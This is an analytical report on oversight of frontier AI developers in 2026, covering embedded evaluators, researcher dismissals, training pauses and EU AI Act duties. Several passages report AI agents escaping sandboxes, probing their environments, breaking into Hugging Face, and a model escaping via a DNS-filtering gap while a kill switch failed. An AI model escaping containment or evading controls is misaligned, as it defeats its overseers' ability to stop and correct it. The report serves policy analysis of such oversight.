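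Employees know things that nobody has written down, so under the proposal, evaluators would interview staff, attend meetings and compare what they hear with the records. If an evaluator asks for more information, the company should either provide it or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

The main argument for continuous access is that a company's models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits. OpenAI's trouble with its agents lasted almost eight weeks. If an evaluator made one three-week visit a year, at a random time, the chance of overlapping with those eight weeks would be (3 + 8)/52, or about 21 percent. With a visit every 13 weeks, the chance would rise to 11/13, or 85 percent. An evaluator who was there during the problem might still miss it, and OpenAI's own staff were there the whole time. But a permanent team would also know the systems better than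 visitors who have to relearn them each time.

Other industries already have outside inspectors on site. US slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Long stays can make inspectors too sympathetic to the people they work beside. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or, if there are too few to rotate, having colleagues outside the company check their findings periodically.

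The proposal's publication rules are stricter than those of METR's August investigation, under which OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information. A company could redact sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted and when it would carry them out. The three-month interval applies only to public reports, so an evaluator could still warn the company the same day.

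Charnock and colleagues would eventually like the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body. They leave this for later because companies might refuse to join a voluntary scheme that could report them to the authorities. In the meantime, they want agreements to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights.

### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before hosting outside evaluators. An evaluator working in the office may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to the assessment, and much of that knowledge would be valuable to rivals. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

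Working on site reduces some of these risks because the company can issue its own laptops, log what evaluators open, and check any material before it leaves the building. A contract can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule might make evaluators less likely to carry secrets to a rival than employees who can move there directly.

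Legal risk is harder to deal with. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had prepared for it about a data breach. An AI company that invites evaluators may also create evidence against itself. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the company about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also want the company to promise not to sue evaluators for testing in good faith within the agreed limits. That promise would protect the evaluators, but the company would still face more legal risk than a competitor that refuses them.

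The authors discuss letting a company withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would distort the public record. If ten companies were assessed and the three with the worst results withdrew, readers would see only the seven more favorable reports. The authors conclude that companies should not be able to block publication, which seems right if the reports are meant to inform people outside the companies.

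The demand on staff time seems easier to bear. Staff have to vet the evaluators, set up their access and answer their questions, but companies already do much of this for every new employee, and standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a few weeks of staff time seems modest by comparison. The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a tighter limit. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs people who can match a company's senior researchers.

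### Evaluator or supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator who works inside an AI company, even one who can publish, is only an auditor. They compare the companies' plans with bank supervision, where a bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay, each ignored warning leads to a stronger one, and the supervisor can ultimately order the bank to act.

For AI, they propose that the companies pay into a shared fund run by an independent body. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive, and whom the company could not dismiss, would have the authority to halt certain activities, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

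Their point about pay is sound but incomplete. METR worked unpaid at OpenAI, yet concern about discouraging future invitations still affected parts of its report. Evaluators who depend on invitations have a reason to be tactful, whoever pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this by asking who can dismiss the supervisor, but a company can also end the arrangement, which is why they think the scheme would eventually need a law.

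The largest difference between the two proposals is the authority to order a stop, since Charnock and colleagues would also send serious concerns to the board. That authority matters most when a company wants to continue. CAST's board could manage without it because the trial's sponsor had no commercial stake and took the board's advice. An AI company may have hundreds of millions of dollars invested in a training run and competitors close behind.

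The proposed list of activities might still have missed the OpenAI incident. If the supervisor could only refuse permission for agents to work outside a sandbox, that power would have been useless in June, because the agents got out on their own and nobody asked for permission. The supervisor would have needed the power to halt a test already under way, and would have had to hear about the 27 June alert soon enough to use it.

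A supervisor can also stop work too soon, as CAST's board might have done on its first, incomplete count. A supervisor of AI development would often have to act on evidence at least as uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract would have to specify what evidence is needed to stop work. The standard would have to be low enough for the supervisor to use this power in practice, but high enough that companies would not have a good reason to refuse the contract.

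Overseers may also leave their powers unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and it used many of its powers but not the strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to report whether anyone has ever used or tested a stop. They also suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long a full independent review took, along with a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next major step. Unresolved findings that pile up from one model to the next would be a clear warning, though a review that takes longer than training is not necessarily a danger.

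A company could grant these powers by contract without waiting for legislation. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members and could suspend or expel them. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything it was doing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

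In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access. The team's members would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-level access on 12 September. Three days earlier, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to him about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the agent incident.

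*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors that month. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but less so for a finding that a manager ignored a warning.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would take part. The company also published protocols on matters such as conflicts of interest, waiting periods, disputes and publication.

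Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest placement with published details, in which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors, and will look at training, tests and internal deployment. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three in METR's March pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

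These projects cover much more than the March pilot, and they include the training stage, where the warnings of 2026 first appeared. But they are not what Altman promised, because Apollo's agreed rules limit its access to a defined scope and both placements have an end date. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the pledge.

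Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the projects and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. OpenAI may well be starting small to learn, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for untried kinds of assessment. The company could settle the question by setting a date for the access Altman described.

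Anthropic made the more specific pledge, but there is less evidence of how far it has followed through. METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents is a response to particular events, not the continuing access that Amodei promised. METR's publication list up to 5 November includes no report from a permanent team at Anthropic. Such a team could still exist, since Anthropic may have chosen another evaluator or the team may be too new to have published anything.

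### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to explain systems, find records and mention problems the evaluators did not know to ask about. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over how they had handled information. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) covered reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

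According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the researchers had done.

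Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three researchers, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

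The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's internal and public statements about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator might share more than the company had approved, believing the evaluator needed it. OpenAI is entitled to protect some information, and no company would admit evaluators if its staff could send them anything they liked.

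Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn. Suppose METR asks for the records of one test, and an engineer knows that another test shows the problem more clearly. After seeing a colleague dismissed over communication with METR, a cautious engineer would probably answer only the question asked, or check with a manager before mentioning the other test. METR might then never learn that the other test existed, even though nobody had decided to hide it. This effect is plausible but has not been measured, and METR's access to OpenAI did continue. METR published the results of its three-week exercise there on 22 October and joined the new programme in November.

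The GovAI design could reduce the conflict. If evaluators use company laptops and cannot take copies away, the company can let them see more inside the building and concentrate on checking what leaves it. Employees could then answer evaluators' questions without first deciding which details are safe to send to another organisation. The legal protections that Charnock and colleagues propose are mainly for evaluators, but the employees who talk to them need protection too.

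OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. To be useful, such rules should clearly specify which questions staff may answer without asking a manager, and protect them from punishment for answering. Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it could report how often OpenAI refused its requests and whether employees felt free to talk.

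## Training pauses and a model withdrawal in 2026

A warning from an embedded evaluator protects people only if someone stops the work. In 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, OpenAI paused parts of its training twice, and Anthropic postponed a training run. Each halt had a different trigger, and little public information exists about the conditions for restarting work.

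### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Brennan Center (2026) describes it as the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July.

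The government had just set out a gentler approach in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that it explicitly created no licensing requirement. The department therefore relied on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. The Brennan Center describes the department's order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

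Little is public about the department's evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the fears were not very serious, and that the administration was continuing a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on safeguards for military use of Claude. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took this as a sign that Anthropic was not being singled out. That weakens the feud explanation but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, whereas Anthropic received an order after releasing its own.

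It is also unclear what Anthropic had to show before 1 July, or whether anyone independent checked it. The order concerned access to finished models, and there is no public sign that it interrupted Anthropic's training of new ones. In early August the administration reportedly finalised its framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

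The Commerce Department had the authority to stop a model and used it within days of a release, which no other overseer of AI did in 2026. But when an ethics board withdraws approval of a drug trial, it applies criteria that the researchers can read. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the model the department stopped was dangerous.

### OpenAI's two pauses

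Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The preliminary Astra results came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not "rule out Critical capability level", according to the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

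On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many tests and training jobs involving Astra were also on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Smaller training runs continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new standard.

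OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons for urgency, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Its statement does not name the person or committee that ordered the pause.

OpenAI set more specific conditions for restarting ordinary research than for restarting its largest run. For ordinary research, it set engineering requirements, such as stronger isolation for any code a model writes and network controls that still hold if one component fails. It estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. Before restarting the largest run, it wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, but it did not say how much would be enough. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed,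 but it did not report that any had checked the restarts.

About a month later, on 20 September, the new safeguards failed when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported the new pause on 26 September and concluded that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

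OpenAI reacted much faster than in the summer, when its tests had continued for almost eight weeks after staff first saw agents reaching the internet. This time it paused training within six days of the escape. But its judgement that the systems were secure enough had proved wrong within weeks. A kill switch that doesn't work is a failure at the last of the five steps, because the system keeps running after someone has decided to stop it.

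OpenAI has since resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it first tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. An outsider could check the internet ban by trying to reach the internet from inside the training system, which would be much easier than checking a general requirement for more evidence of alignment. The check would have to be thorough, because many of the sandboxes that agents escaped from in the summer were also supposed to have no internet access.

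### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

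This was a change of position. In mid-August, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Customers kept access to existing models during the delay, and other research continued. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment from the teams that advance its models' abilities. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports for CNN that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

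In his paragraph on the delay, Amodei gives a January date for starting pretraining but does not define how secure the weights or how well aligned the models must be before it begins. The words "at least" allow for a longer delay, but only Anthropic can judge whether one is needed.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, including the staff transfers. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The suspicion is speculative, but an outsider can't rule it out without knowing the original schedule. Belfield proposes that companies disclose the dates of a training run beforehand, which would supply that schedule.

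Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could look at the schedule and at how Anthropic used the computers instead, but none is known to have publicly confirmed the delay.

### Halts that the safety frameworks did not require

Most developers' frameworks contain conditions for halting, but those conditions played a small part in these events. OpenAI's August pause comes closest to following a framework as written. Fortune reports that the *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI applied this rule cautiously, acting when it only suspected that Astra was at that level. But it treated development as many separate jobs and let those with adequate safeguards continue.

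The condition also depended on a model's abilities, but the summer's most urgent evidence was about behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on other models. The trigger for the September pause was also an escape. A framework that considers only abilities can miss a less capable model that repeatedly escapes its sandbox. OpenAI partly accepted this in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

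Soon after the Critical condition first mattered, OpenAI planned to revise the framework. The revision could add the missing conditions on behaviour, and OpenAI says it will bring its safeguards together across training and release. But a company rewriting a rule that has just delayed it by several weeks has an obvious reason to loosen it. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use.

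Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now commits it to delay only in particular situations, and Amodei presented the November delay as a voluntary step to reach a higher standard. The delay is evidence that a company may stop even when no rule forces it to. It is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop again, since the company could have chosen not to delay without breaking a commitment.

Adler made a similar criticism in September, after Anthropic announced an earlier, temporary change of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

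### How many days a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

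Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The share is small because pretraining is only one way to make progress. Researchers can still use existing models to write code, test new methods and improve later stages of training. When pretraining starts in January, it may also benefit from what they learned in the meantime.

Anthropic's other step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment. For legislation, he proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

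*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its figures are therefore not an independent check on Lifland's.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
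| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A wait costs less than its full length each time because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose research moves at speed *v* with the old model and at a higher speed *u* with the new one. A wait of *w* days then loses about

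*w* × (1 − *v*/*u*) days.

If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. The total delay can still exceed 60 days because the wait applies to every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, though Anthropic would lose all 84 only if it did no research during them. Häggström considers the offer grossly inadequate.

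These forecasts are very uncertain. Lifland describes the figures for 60 to 90 days as medians of wide distributions. They also generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that improved its models in many small steps could argue that no single new version qualified.

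Even so, the estimates make it hard to see how the proposal could achieve Amodei's aim. In his September essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock, he hoped that pacing might give "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. By their estimate, a 60-day wait delays those capabilities by about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days for each AI model. The AI Futures Project thinks that many years are necessary and that the United States could not slow down for that long without an agreement with China.

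A waiting period may be more useful for oversight than for slowing development, because it guarantees time to examine a finished model before it is used to change its successors. A 14-day wait is too short for work like METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring or its longer reviews of the company's risk reports, while 60 to 90 days would leave time for most such work. The benefit depends on whether reviewers get access on the first day and can extend the wait if they find a problem. A company could also let 90 days pass without testing anything.

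The wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents escaped while OpenAI was still training and testing the models. Amodei also proposes that companies be required to assess the risks each time they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and that the government be able to block either step through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports this power but expects judgements about risk to be disputed, because the science of assessing AI risk is still immature.

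### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that developers should limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, though these limits can change over time. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

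Under the second principle, a company would need a new justification at each threshold, much as OpenAI had already suggested for reinforcement learning runs. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass.

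To compare models from different companies, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*, then over *N* words its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words, so comparing models fairly requires testing them on the same text and adjusting for how each one divides it. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival companies to adopt the measure.

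Perplexity is objective and takes little compute to calculate, and a company can measure it throughout pretraining. But it has a serious weakness as a warning of danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The agents' habit of probing their surroundings grew during reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could have missed it. Oversight would have to rely mainly on the other tests.

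Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." This criticism of the first principle is fair, since a limit that can always move may never stop anyone. The second principle could be a real limit if someone other than the developer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had called for common measurements and complementary national and international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, and these might provide that outside assessment.

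Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can check a cap by counting computers, whereas a threshold requires people to agree that a model is safe. But a cap would slow harmless as well as dangerous research, and it would not show whether a particular model was misbehaving.

### The cost of stopping alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to describe the companies' problem. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing because it can overtake rivals that pause and avoid falling behind those that don't.

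Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Fudan University summarises the argument that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind commercially and technically without achieving its wider safety aims. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

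A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this reasoning with a company that believes the transition to very powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well under its own control and a 60 percent chance under a rival's. To that company, stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid if those figures are right, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one. The argument also assumes that one company's pause doesn't change what others do. Amodei himself argues that responsible practices spread, because recruits and customers reward them and other companies then copy them.

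Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's figure of two to three days, but both can be true if a product reaches customers six weeks late while the underlying research barely slows. In that case, Anthropic would be giving up considerable commercial advantage for very little extra time before dangerous abilities arrive.

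The events of 2026 show that a leading company can at least survive a short pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that pausing puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its plans, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost Anthropic little, or the proposed rules to help it, but the shares may also have risen for unrelated reasons.

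### Whether the rules would favour incumbents

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Some critics said this could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Others pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says all the criticism had merit. The later pauses partly answer the second complaint, but whether regulatory capture occurs depends on how legislators write the rules.

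Some costs would be harder for a newcomer to bear. Larger companies use more computing power and so pay more to run a monitoring system, but designing the system, writing risk assessments and hosting evaluators cost large and small companies more similar amounts. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and a new developer might have to wait for them while established companies already had a team on site.

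The waiting period could put the leading company at a disadvantage. Suppose one company trains a model well ahead of all others and must wait 90 days before using it for research. A competitor finishes an equally capable model two months later. If the law requires comparing each model with the best in the industry, the competitor's model does not count as a significant advance, so the competitor can use it immediately, a month before the leader can use its own. If the law requires comparing each model with the same company's previous one, both companies must wait 90 days and the leader keeps its two-month lead. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" does not specify which comparison applies.

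Thresholds raise a similar timing problem. A company that crossed one before the rule took effect would keep its model, while a later entrant would first have to prove its safeguards. Legislators could reduce this advantage by applying the same test to models already in use. They would also need to choose the measurements independently, because OpenAI already knows its own scores on the measure it is proposing.

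## Continuing duties under EU law, US state laws and the White House accord

Companies made most of the halts of 2026 by choice and could reverse them at will. Laws in the European Union and several US states also impose duties on developers that continue after work on a model has begun, and six companies accepted further duties in an agreement with the White House. Under all these arrangements, developers do most of the examining themselves, and the authorities mainly read their reports. Where the authorities can order a stop, the order applies to a finished model.

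### What the EU requires during a model's life

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) poses this risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, so the Commission can learn of a training run before it ends.

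Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer has a continuing duty to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The Act gives few details on timing, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

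Under the Code, a company carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses in advance, such as a date, an amount of computation, a stage of development or a wider group of users. The EU rules therefore require checks during training, but the developer's own staff carry them out.

The choice of trigger points affects how long a problem can go unnoticed. Suppose a company tests its model each time the total computation doubles, and training runs at a constant speed for 16 weeks. The last test before the end will come at eight weeks, halfway through. A behavior that develops in the second half, as the agents' probing did at OpenAI, could go unexamined until training is over. Weekly tests would avoid this problem but cost more.

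After release, the company must update its report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, if it has reason to think its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. New tools, further training or a serious incident could all be reasons. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed version. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. Medical researchers face a similar rule when they want to change a study, but they need the ethics board's approval rather than just their own assessment, which is all an AI company has to complete.

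The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter while evaluators are scarce. The evaluators help assess a model for the market, but the Code does not give them a permanent place inside the company during training.

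The Code's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so the deadlines speed up reporting but not detection. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, about 55 days after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet. Under the five-day rule, a report on 25 July would still have been on time.

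### The Commission's powers and its inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model's source code, and evaluate the model itself or through experts it appoints. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a model that may pose a concrete risk. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.

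These last powers concern the market, and the Act does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run. An order to reduce a risk might in practice force a company to change how it trains, but no company has yet tested how far such an order could go.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. A fine that large could influence how much a company spends on containing its models, but it would come long after any incident.

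OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that, as a first step, the office had sent formal requests to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The office also asked, rightly given the OpenAI incident, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

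According to a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), the Commission then asked a second round of questions about how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies were changing their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to publish the number of incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not found either company in breach of the Act.

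If the investigations open in December, they will start about five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. This is fast compared with the five years that the US research protections office spent on some ethics boards, but the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about three days, so the inquiries could not have interrupted the incident. They can establish what went wrong and perhaps deter a repetition.

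### Whether the law reaches internal tests

The companies may have a strong defence. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. 黃 reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing.

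The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because a university laboratory should be able to test a model without first meeting the rules for a commercial product, and a company needs to be free to discover that a model is dangerous. But most of the warning signs at OpenAI appeared during research. If the exclusion covers everything a company does before release, the EU's rules would not apply to the stage at which the agents learned to get around their restrictions.

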